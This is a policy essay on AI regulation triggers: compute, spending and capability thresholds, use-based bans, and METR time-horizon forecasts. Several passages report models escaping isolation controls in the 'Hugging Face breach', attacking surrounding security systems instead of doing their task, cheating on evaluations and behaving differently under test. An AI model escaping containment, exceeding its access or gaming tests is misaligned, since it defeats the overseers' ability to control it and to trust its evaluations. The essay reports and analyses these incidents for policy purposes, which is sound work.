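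The EU has a lower threshold and more exceptions to it. The AI Act puts a model in its upper tier if the model has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to meet this standard. The provider can rebut the presumption but must supply the evidence, and the model stays in the upper tier if the European Commission finds the arguments insufficient.

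The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, include the number of parameters, the data, the training compute, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The 70-billion-parameter model could therefore enter the upper tier partly because of its popularity.

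For the lower tier, which covers all general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a threshold of 10²³ operations together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and allows exceptions above and below the threshold. For example, a model that used 10²⁴ operations but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. The Commission chose a number because it thought it was not feasible to list precisely the abilities that make a model general, a difficulty that anyone drafting a definition of AGI would also face.

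The EU was arguing about its upper threshold before the rules began to apply in August 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to the other criteria for systemic risk. The European Commission's consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

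California's SB 53 combines compute with company size. Anyone who trains or starts training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer whose revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year is classed as "large" and must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. State officials review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

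New York's RAISE Act originally required a model's training compute to have cost at least $100 million, and it separately covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language. Illinois has passed a law with the same definition.

South Korea's framework act on AI, in force since January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ operations. To qualify, a system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a broad and serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights.

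| Law | Training compute | Other ways in | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | 10²⁵ | Capability tests, designation | The provider rebuts the presumption |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | None | Revenue of $500 million or less, for the stricter duties only |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10²⁶ | None | Same as California |
| South Korea | 10²⁶ | Designation | The system fails the technology or risk condition |

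Few other places have anything comparable. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers nineteen countries and the EU, but not the United States and China, where companies build the most advanced models. Seventeen of the twenty define general-purpose AI or something similar. In fifteen of those, a model falls under the definition if it fits a written description or produces a certain kind of content. Only the EU and South Korea add a capability trigger and a power to designate models.

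Even that count overstates the use of capability tests, because Schwab and colleagues classify a compute threshold as a capability trigger. None of the jurisdictions in their sample has its own frontier developer, so a high compute threshold would apply only to foreign companies. This may explain why so few legislatures adopted one. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample has a binding law that requires developers to evaluate their models.

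### Why the numbers drift

The level of capability that a fixed threshold represents rises or falls as the technology changes. Bullock and colleagues describe compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warn that rules based on layers of proxies easily become disconnected from their purpose.

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations achieve what took 10²⁵ a little over two years earlier. DeepSeek's V3 beat Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months before it, on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, with less than a tenth of the training compute. Meta's model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the EU's presumption covers it but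 not V3. Training compute can also fall as models improve within one company. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, its weaker predecessor.

An early version of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, even if it was trained with less compute. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which excluded models that were cheaper to train. SB 53 includes neither the performance clause nor the cost minimum.

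A reasoning model also improves when it uses more compute to answer a question, but no training threshold counts that compute. A model does about two operations per parameter for every token it writes, so the 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a thousand-token answer. If it writes a million tokens of reasoning first, it needs about a thousand times as many operations and may solve a much harder problem, but its training compute is still 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

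*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, treats this as a basic flaw in compute thresholds. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which came out shortly before Newsom's veto. The smaller version, o1-mini, would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047, although it was better at programming than many frontier models. Many small models working in parallel might also be as dangerous as one large one, even with each under the threshold.

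Distillation lets a developer avoid much of the training cost, because the small model learns its abilities from a model that somebody else paid to train. New York's original text addressed this, but under the amended version, two models with the same abilities can face different rules because one was distilled from the other.

It is also unclear what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute it used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that it restarted from an earlier point. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all of its use might count. Legislatures may answer these questions differently. The EU's AI Act includes the generation of artificial data in the total. SB 53 includes the original training run and later modifications such as fine-tuning, but doesn't mention artificial data. A developer near 10²⁶ could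 therefore get two totals for one model, and would have a reason to prefer the lower one. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, who annotated these definitions for Aspen Digital, worry that developers will focus on staying below a threshold instead of on safety.

Meanwhile, growth in training compute pushes ordinary models over the compute thresholds. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶, in February 2025. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above that figure by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In the EU, tens of models were about to pass 10²⁵ in the spring of 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The right to rebut the presumption helps, since a provider whose model is well behind the best ones has a good case. But the Commission has to read every submission, and it could end up spending much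 of its time on the least worrying models in the tier.

Changing the number can't fix all these kinds of drift. If the EU raised its threshold to 10²⁶, dozens of unremarkable models would leave the upper tier, but so would any highly capable model trained with less compute than that. If it lowered the threshold to catch efficient models, it would also bring in many more ordinary ones. Updating the threshold keeps the list to a manageable length, which helps a regulator with a small staff, but doesn't make it a list of the most dangerous models.

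### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating developers instead. Their sample statute applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The rules would cover the company's conduct as a whole, including how it vets employees and guards its research.

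Regulating companies rather than individual models is attractive because some of the worst dangers don't come from any one model. A company might protect a powerful new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might quietly abolish the internal committee meant to stop a reckless release. Or it might have two models that are each fairly safe, one a highly capable agent with no knowledge of pathogens and the other a weak model with extensive knowledge of them, and let them work together. A rule that covers only models above a threshold would miss all three dangers.

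A rule that applies to companies also avoids having to define a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models and the surrounding software, so a law that requires disclosures for each new model has to say how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities they had found, and again before any decision likely to produce a large gain in capabilities, whether the company called the result a new model or an update.

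They expect a spending threshold to need less frequent updating than a technical one, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. That is probably true of the companies, but the dollar amount may still need frequent updating, since the cost of staying at the frontier has risen quickly and a billion dollars could one day be an ordinary budget. Spending is also hard to count. Suppose a developer buys $3 billion of chips in one year and spends $600 million on salaries and electricity in the next. It may do more research in the second year, but whether it is still over the threshold depends on how the law treats the cost of the chips.

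Companies might also split their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot in an industry with so few companies. SB 53 takes this precaution by including affiliates' revenue in a company's total.

Their statute only partly avoids the problem of defining AGI, because it has to specify which research counts. It covers work meant to give a model abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition" in reasoning or adaptability. That is close to a definition of AGI, but it applies to what the developer is trying to build. A court would find this much easier to judge than whether the developer had succeeded, because companies that want to build AGI generally tell their investors.

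### Small and new developers

Company size is a poor test for developers that are new, efficient or not selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars while planning to release no product before superintelligence. A company like that could train the most capable model in the world with no revenue. Under SB 53 it would be a frontier developer once it used 10²⁶ operations, but it would not have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A spending test works better, and the clause about planned spending would cover a well-funded new company in its first year.

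Neither test covers a small company that builds on somebody else's work. Suppose a developer releases the 400-billion-parameter model for anyone to download, and a start-up trains it further until it is excellent at breaking into computers. If the start-up uses 370,000 chip-hours, as in the Commission's example, it adds less than 2% to the original 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The combined total is well below 10²⁶ operations, so the American state laws don't apply. At $2 per chip-hour, the extra training costs $740,000, less than a thousandth of Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold.

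The EU's rules would probably miss the start-up too. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies a model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, the threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about eighteen times what the start-up used. The original developer still has duties, but it may never learn about the new version.

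Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for that case. Strict controls on who may possess or use those models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They would spend heavily on protecting infrastructure against attack, and they argue that the leading developers would still need rules of their own. That is a reasonable defence of regulating large companies, but their concession means that a legislature mainly worried about cheap biological or cyber weapons shouldn't rely on company size.

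### Neither number shows that AGI is near

If a legislature had chosen 10²⁶ operations as the sign that AGI was near, the phase would have begun with Grok 3 in February 2025. GPT-5 came out six months later and scored only 57 out of 100 on the ten-ability test of Hendrycks and colleagues. The Biden administration picked 10²⁶ to catch the next generation of models, and nothing connects it to human-level ability, though someone who expects AGI by 2028 could still call the early date a good warning. GPT-5 also took less compute than a weaker model before it, and the first AGI could too.

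Spending is a somewhat better proxy for the phase, because investors put more money into AI when they expect it to become more capable. But spending also rises when chips are scarce and falls when share prices do. A crash in AI stocks could push a developer's spending below $1 billion a year without making its existing models less dangerous, and a law that used spending to measure the phase would then become less strict. Revenue is an even worse proxy, because a company can pass $500 million by selling an unremarkable model to many customers.

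The EU's comparison with "the most advanced" models follows the frontier, but a frontier exists whether or not AI is progressing. If progress stopped tomorrow, the Act would still cover the models that matched the best ones.

These faults matter much less when the law is only choosing whom to examine, because a developer included by mistake only has to file some reports. A legislature could therefore require any developer that passes either a compute threshold or a spending threshold to report and give inspectors access. SB 53 applies its stricter duties only to developers that pass both of its tests, which spares more companies but lets a laboratory without a product avoid those duties, however rich it is.

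The legislature would also need to provide a power of designation like the EU's, so that the regulator could add a start-up whose model turns out to be dangerous, and a right of rebuttal for companies that don't belong on the list. Compute records and company accounts would be little help with designation, because the developers that most need to be added are those whose compute use and finances give no sign of danger. The regulator would have to learn what their models can do.

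## Should rules depend on what AI can already do?

Some people who want the law to deal with today's AI would test what a model can do and let the results decide which rules apply. Others would regulate how people use AI and the harm that follows, and they think talk of AGI distracts from both. The two groups would disagree about a model that could break into a power company's network but that customers use only for spreadsheets. The first group would want safeguards before anyone tried to use it for a break-in, while the second would leave it alone.

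### A milestone that changes nothing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think a company's announcement of AGI should not affect policy. *AGI is not a milestone*, which they published in AI Snake Oil in 2025, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone because a nuclear explosion is obvious and the weapon helped end a war. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to be hard to observe and to have little immediate effect.

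Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a technology has large economic effects only after firms build products around it, train their staff and reorganise, which took decades with electricity and computing. They like the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, which is about economically valuable work, because it measures something important, but they call testing for it in a laboratory a category error. Whether AI can replace a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. The definition describes the state of the world as much as the machine, so a regulator could confirm that a system had met it only years after its release.

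On danger, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, the ability to solve a given task, from power, the ability to change the world. A system's power depends on what its surroundings allow, and people design those surroundings. A highly capable system has little power if it has no internet access and a person must approve every step. They therefore reject the idea of a critical point in AI's development after which people can't stay in control.

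Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) favours resilience, which means limiting the damage from whatever goes wrong. It opposes drastic restrictions based on fear of superintelligence, because these would do harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. It does support rules that reinforce the commercial reasons for keeping AI under supervision. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that the paper's argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

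*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but says it does not follow that AI is normal. The economic argument also applies less widely than it seems to. AI spreads slowly through the economy because thousands of organisations have to change how they work, but a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs only one capable model.

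The distinction between capability and power looked weaker after the Hugging Face breach. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, an October 2026 policy paper from OpenAI, describes how the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. A system that is good at breaking into computers can increase its own power, so its designers don't fully control what it can reach. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for a test, and that the company believes its normal safeguards would have prevented the breach. The system's surroundings did matter, but designers need to know what the system can do to make those surroundings safe enough.

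Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement and asked for early-warning systems. They complained that no definition of AGI measures it. Both have since contributed to a major study of frontier risks, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser. The report doesn't necessarily represent each contributor's views, but it is consistent to think AGI a useless milestone and still want to study particular dangers.

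### Does talk of AGI serve the companies?

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI companies have promised AGI within a few years and have enormous incentives to declare that some system qualifies. Other critics say the companies benefit even from their own warnings, which draw attention away from harm their products already do. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made a similar complaint about an open letter that called for a pause in training. They wanted regulators to address the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies.

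OpenAI's behaviour in 2023 gave the critics a good example. In May, Sam Altman asked US senators for an agency to license the most capable models. In June, *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's high-risk category. A future licensing scheme would have had little immediate effect on OpenAI, while the high-risk rules would have covered what it was already selling. In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) criticise executives who talk only about long-term risks while fighting regulation today. They also think the long-term risks are real, and the two positions are compatible because a company can have a selfish reason to repeat a true warning.

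Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether the warnings distract people, using three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The result doesn't settle what happens in a parliament, where legislators have limited time. The EU's recent record suggests that worry about costs to business, much more than concern about AGI, has delayed protections against present harms. In 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI, which cover uses such as hiring, to December 2027 and later. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the package containing this delay as part of an effort to make Europe more competitive.

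By October 2026, OpenAI was asking governments to set safeguards now and strengthen them "as capabilities evolve". This proposal is harder to dismiss as a delaying tactic, although it still leaves the strictest rules for later.

### From a threat to a duty

The capability approach addresses frontier dangers without waiting for AGI. Whoever writes a capability threshold has to describe a threat, identify the ability that attackers now lack, design a test for it, choose a passing score, and set the duties that apply when a model passes. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, and that most such efforts remain voluntary.

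The top cybersecurity level in OpenAI's framework is "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating, which no earlier model had received.

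OpenAI had several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra also did well on that test. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found its own ways past the defenses of both.

The duties followed from the threat that criminals might use the model and the threat that it might attack something without permission. Protection against criminals has to be ready when the developer releases a model, and protection against unauthorised action as soon as employees start running it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it worked on both protections, and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. When testers tried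 to trick the model into giving forbidden help, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model still gave forbidden help in about one attempt in twelve, the company also monitors how people use it.

This if-then commitment visibly changed what OpenAI did. The company also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". A law could assign any of those tasks to someone else.

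A capability threshold can also miss a model that is less able but worse behaved. The Hugging Face breach happened before any OpenAI model had the Critical rating. OpenAI later built a test, based on the breach, of whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means. Duties that begin only at an expert level of hacking would have started too late to cover these accidents.

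### What a failed test leaves open

A model that passes a fair test has the ability in question. A model that fails may have it too.

A test can miss a dangerous ability by chance. Suppose a model succeeds at some attack 3% of the time. A tester who tries the attack ten times has a 74% chance of seeing only failures (0.97¹⁰). A criminal who tries it 100 times has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). If each run costs $168, about what a typical success cost in a British test of GPT-6.2 Astra, the criminal spends $16,800. Failed attempts may alert the defenders and make repetition harder, but the criminal can move on to another company.

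Testers may also give a model too little time or poor tools. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

METR (2026) had this problem in June, when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that discarding those attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours (less than two working days) to 11,400 hours (more than five working years). A regulator with a threshold of 40 hours could not have determined whether the model had crossed it. METR still concluded, mostly from other benchmarks and the general trend, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

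One remedy is to reverse the burden of proof, so that precautions begin unless the developer can rule the ability out. OpenAI's August announcement followed this approach, as did several companies' decisions in 2025 to add safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This approach produces more false alarms. If tests keep getting less reliable, developers will be able to rule out less and less, and the precautions will eventually cover every strong model.

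### Eleven out of eleven, and twelve out of twelve

In April 2026, an AI completed one of the simulated company networks that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses to test advanced models. It was the first to do so. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and that the network was small and weakly defended. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. AISI designed it with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted way in.

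Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results, which AISI published on December 1.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate, despite the small number. If the model's true success rate on this network were 78%, it would have only a 5% chance of such a streak.

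The test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. The missing defenders may matter most, because Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September, found that the model was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection (52% against 51%). A company whose staff watch its network might do considerably better than Zero Energy did.

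Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. OpenAI had just reported success against hardened software, and AISI later concluded that its own results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. The three testers used different targets, so they could all be right. But if a law said only "hardened targets", whether it covered GPT-6 Astra would have depended on which tester the regulator relied on.

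Suppose a law had required that, once a model could break into a well-defended network, its developer had to test its safeguards, restrict its most dangerous functions to vetted users and protect its weights. The date these duties began for GPT-6 Astra would have depended on what counted as proof that it could break into such a network.

| Evidence the law requires | When it appeared in 2026 | Compared with release on September 3 |
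|---|---|---|
| The developer can't rule out the ability | August | Before |
| The developer's own tests show it | By September 1 | At least two days before |
| A government test shows it | December 1, when AISI published | Up to 89 days after |
| Officials report a rise in AI-assisted attacks | November 24 | 82 days after |

Under either of the first two rules, the law would have required every developer to do roughly what OpenAI did voluntarily. Under the government-test rule, the duties would have come far too late, because OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access on the first day and planned to include all paying ChatGPT users within days. This delay was avoidable. The network took months to build, but AISI needed only four days, from November 10 to 13, to test a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. A government that builds its tests in advance and has a right to early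 access could finish testing before most launches.

A regulator that ties rules to what AI can do would also have to keep building new tests. The success rate on Zero Energy, for example, can't rise any further, so a better model can now be identified on that test only by the time and cost of a run.

### What the attackers were using

The last row of that table is a reason not to rely on frontier thresholds alone. On September 22, Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, Martin still found no sign of one (*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

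*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the rise largely to widely available hacking software combined with either "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness. A duty that began at OpenAI's Critical level would not have affected the open models.

This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience, since most of the victims needed ordinary security more than a rule about the world's most advanced model. It is weaker evidence against such a rule. Attackers relied on old weaknesses because those were enough, but Zero Energy was built without the obvious ones. If models that can defeat a hardened network become as cheap and available as this year's open models, the standard advice will protect fewer people.

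### An app from 2019 and a ban from 2026

The EU's new ban on "nudification" regulates how AI is used and does not depend on a theory of where AI is heading. Nudification software turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a sexual image without their consent. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban forbids companies to market AI systems for this purpose or without reasonable safety measures against it. It also applies to deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems in their work, and covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

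A regulator can enforce such a ban with evidence that victims already have. To show that an app produced a particular image, nobody needs access to the model's weights or an estimate of its training compute. Courts will have to decide which safety measures are "reasonable", but they will have many cases to work with, as they do in negligence law.

The clause on safety measures goes beyond use. It covers a general image generator that can undress a stranger in a picture if the maker didn't take reasonable steps to prevent this, even if the maker never wanted it used that way. This is close to a capability rule, because the duty begins when a product can do a specified harm. Use-based rules also have gaps. The AI Act's general definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a teenager who makes a fake picture of a classmate would probably fall under national criminal law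 instead.

The harm from nudification apps was plain years before the EU banned them. DeepNude, an app that removed women's clothes from photographs, became notorious in June 2019. Its creator withdrew it within days, but copies and imitators spread. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* records that the Act's first prohibitions took effect in February 2025. They did not include nudification. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of women and children in large numbers. In March, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* position proposed a ban. Negotiators agreed on one in May, in the same package that postponed the high-risk rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* gives December 2 as the date the ban began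 to apply.

That is almost seven and a half years after DeepNude, but only about eight months after Parliament took up the idea. Lawmakers could define the harm easily enough once they tried, but they lacked the will to try until there was a scandal on a major platform. Michael McNamara, an MEP who helped steer the law through Parliament, said that the apps affect "real people, overwhelmingly women" (European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, June 2026). The delay harmed them. Waiting for a scandal would be unacceptable with a system that could cause a pandemic.

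### The evidence dilemma

AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Bengio and colleagues call the problem this creates for governments the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Capability thresholds are a partial solution because they require only evidence that a model *could* do harm, so rules can apply before anyone has used it that way. But they only help with dangers that people have described and thought to test for. Even a known danger may go unregulated, as DeepNude did, though nobody needed a forecast to see the harm it could do.

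A government can also ask for less evidence when a measure is cheap. If a precaution costs society C and would prevent a harm of size H, it is worth taking when the probability of the harm exceeds C/H. For example, a one-month release delay that costs $200 million and prevents a $10 billion disaster is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 2%. A long ban that costs $5 billion and prevents the same disaster would need a chance above 50%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows H for a new kind of danger. But the comparison shows why being unable to rule out a disaster may justify holding a model back for a few weeks but not banning it permanently.

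Keeping an early rule from becoming entrenched is easier than making up for a late one. A legislature can limit the harm from a mistaken precaution by giving the rule an expiry date or requiring a review after two years, though companies and officials who are used to the rule may still defend it when the date comes. Some early rules also supply the missing evidence that makes it hard to decide when to regulate. If developers have to report test results and accidents, a regulator learns something even if the feared capability never appears.

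### Rules now as preparation for later

Tokson and colleagues make the most hopeful reply. They think laws against present harms lay the groundwork for controlling more advanced systems, because amending an existing law when a new threat appears is easier than passing a new one. Testing can also serve both purposes, since testers who try to make a model produce abusive text also learn how easily people can manipulate it and what dangerous information it contains. And public concern about catastrophe can increase support for rules that protect job applicants today.

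The nudification ban illustrates the point about amendment well. Parliament added prohibitions within a year to an existing list in a law whose regulators were already at work. AISI is another good example of preparation, although it isn't a regulator. Britain founded it in 2023, when the best models were far from being able to defeat a hardened network, so by 2026 it had staff who could build such a network.

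But the skills officials gain from regulating today's AI don't always transfer to more advanced systems. Checking whether an image app has a working filter doesn't teach an official how to test an agent that may recognise the test. A regulator with thousands of complaints about chatbots and hiring software may also have no time for the few frontier laboratories. And supporters of present-day rules don't all want the same institutions. Tokson and colleagues suggest that laws on immediate harms might deter open-source AI, which they consider a benefit because open models are hard to regulate. Someone who prioritises resilience might disagree, since defenders use open models too.

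Even a quick amendment may be slow compared with the pace of AI's cyber progress. The nudification ban took about eight months from Parliament's proposal to the day it applied. In April, AISI first saw a model get through a weakly defended network, and less than five months later OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical.

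## Would a trigger act in time, and who should decide that it is met?

A well-drafted trigger is little use if AI has outgrown the rule before the rule takes effect. The best-known measure of how fast that could happen is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI system completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues reported on November 20, 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

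*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR times human experts on each task, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If k were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 6¾ hours or less. An employer who needed reliable work would therefore care about a much shorter horizon than the 50% horizon reported in headlines.

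### Five doublings in 18 months

On December 2, 2026, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act, which would put frontier models under federal safety standards. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this delay the bill's biggest problem. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would double five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase. A horizon of 27 hours would become 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

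This is an extrapolation. Nobody knows whether the trend will last another 18 months, and the result is very sensitive to the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth | Where 27 hours would end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 months (10% faster) | 5.6 | 47-fold | 1,270 hours |
| 3.6 months | 5 | 32-fold | 864 hours |
| 4 months (10% slower) | 4.5 | 23-fold | 630 hours |
| 7 months (METR's original estimate) | 2.6 | 6-fold | 160 hours |

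People have expected the trend to slow before. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, written early in 2026, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not come by November. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, noted that the trend from 2019 to 2025 would have put the best horizon somewhat below 20 hours at the end of 2026. Within a month, the researcher's forecasts for that year looked much too conservative.

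The doubling time also depends fairly little on how METR handles its data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exactly known, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. A law that took effect at a horizon of 100 hours might therefore start more than four months early or late because of that error alone.

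Long tasks are also scarce. In METR's January version, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. The November set has much longer tasks, but progress on them may be weak evidence of progress on work that is hard to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. However, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

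Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a bigger objection, using data from OpenAI and Google on what their models accomplish in real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons expected from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict. Part of the gap may arise because Naam inferred the METR figures from the models' scores on another index. But a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so someone who trusted the company data could think the chart is roughly 18 months ahead of ordinary office work.

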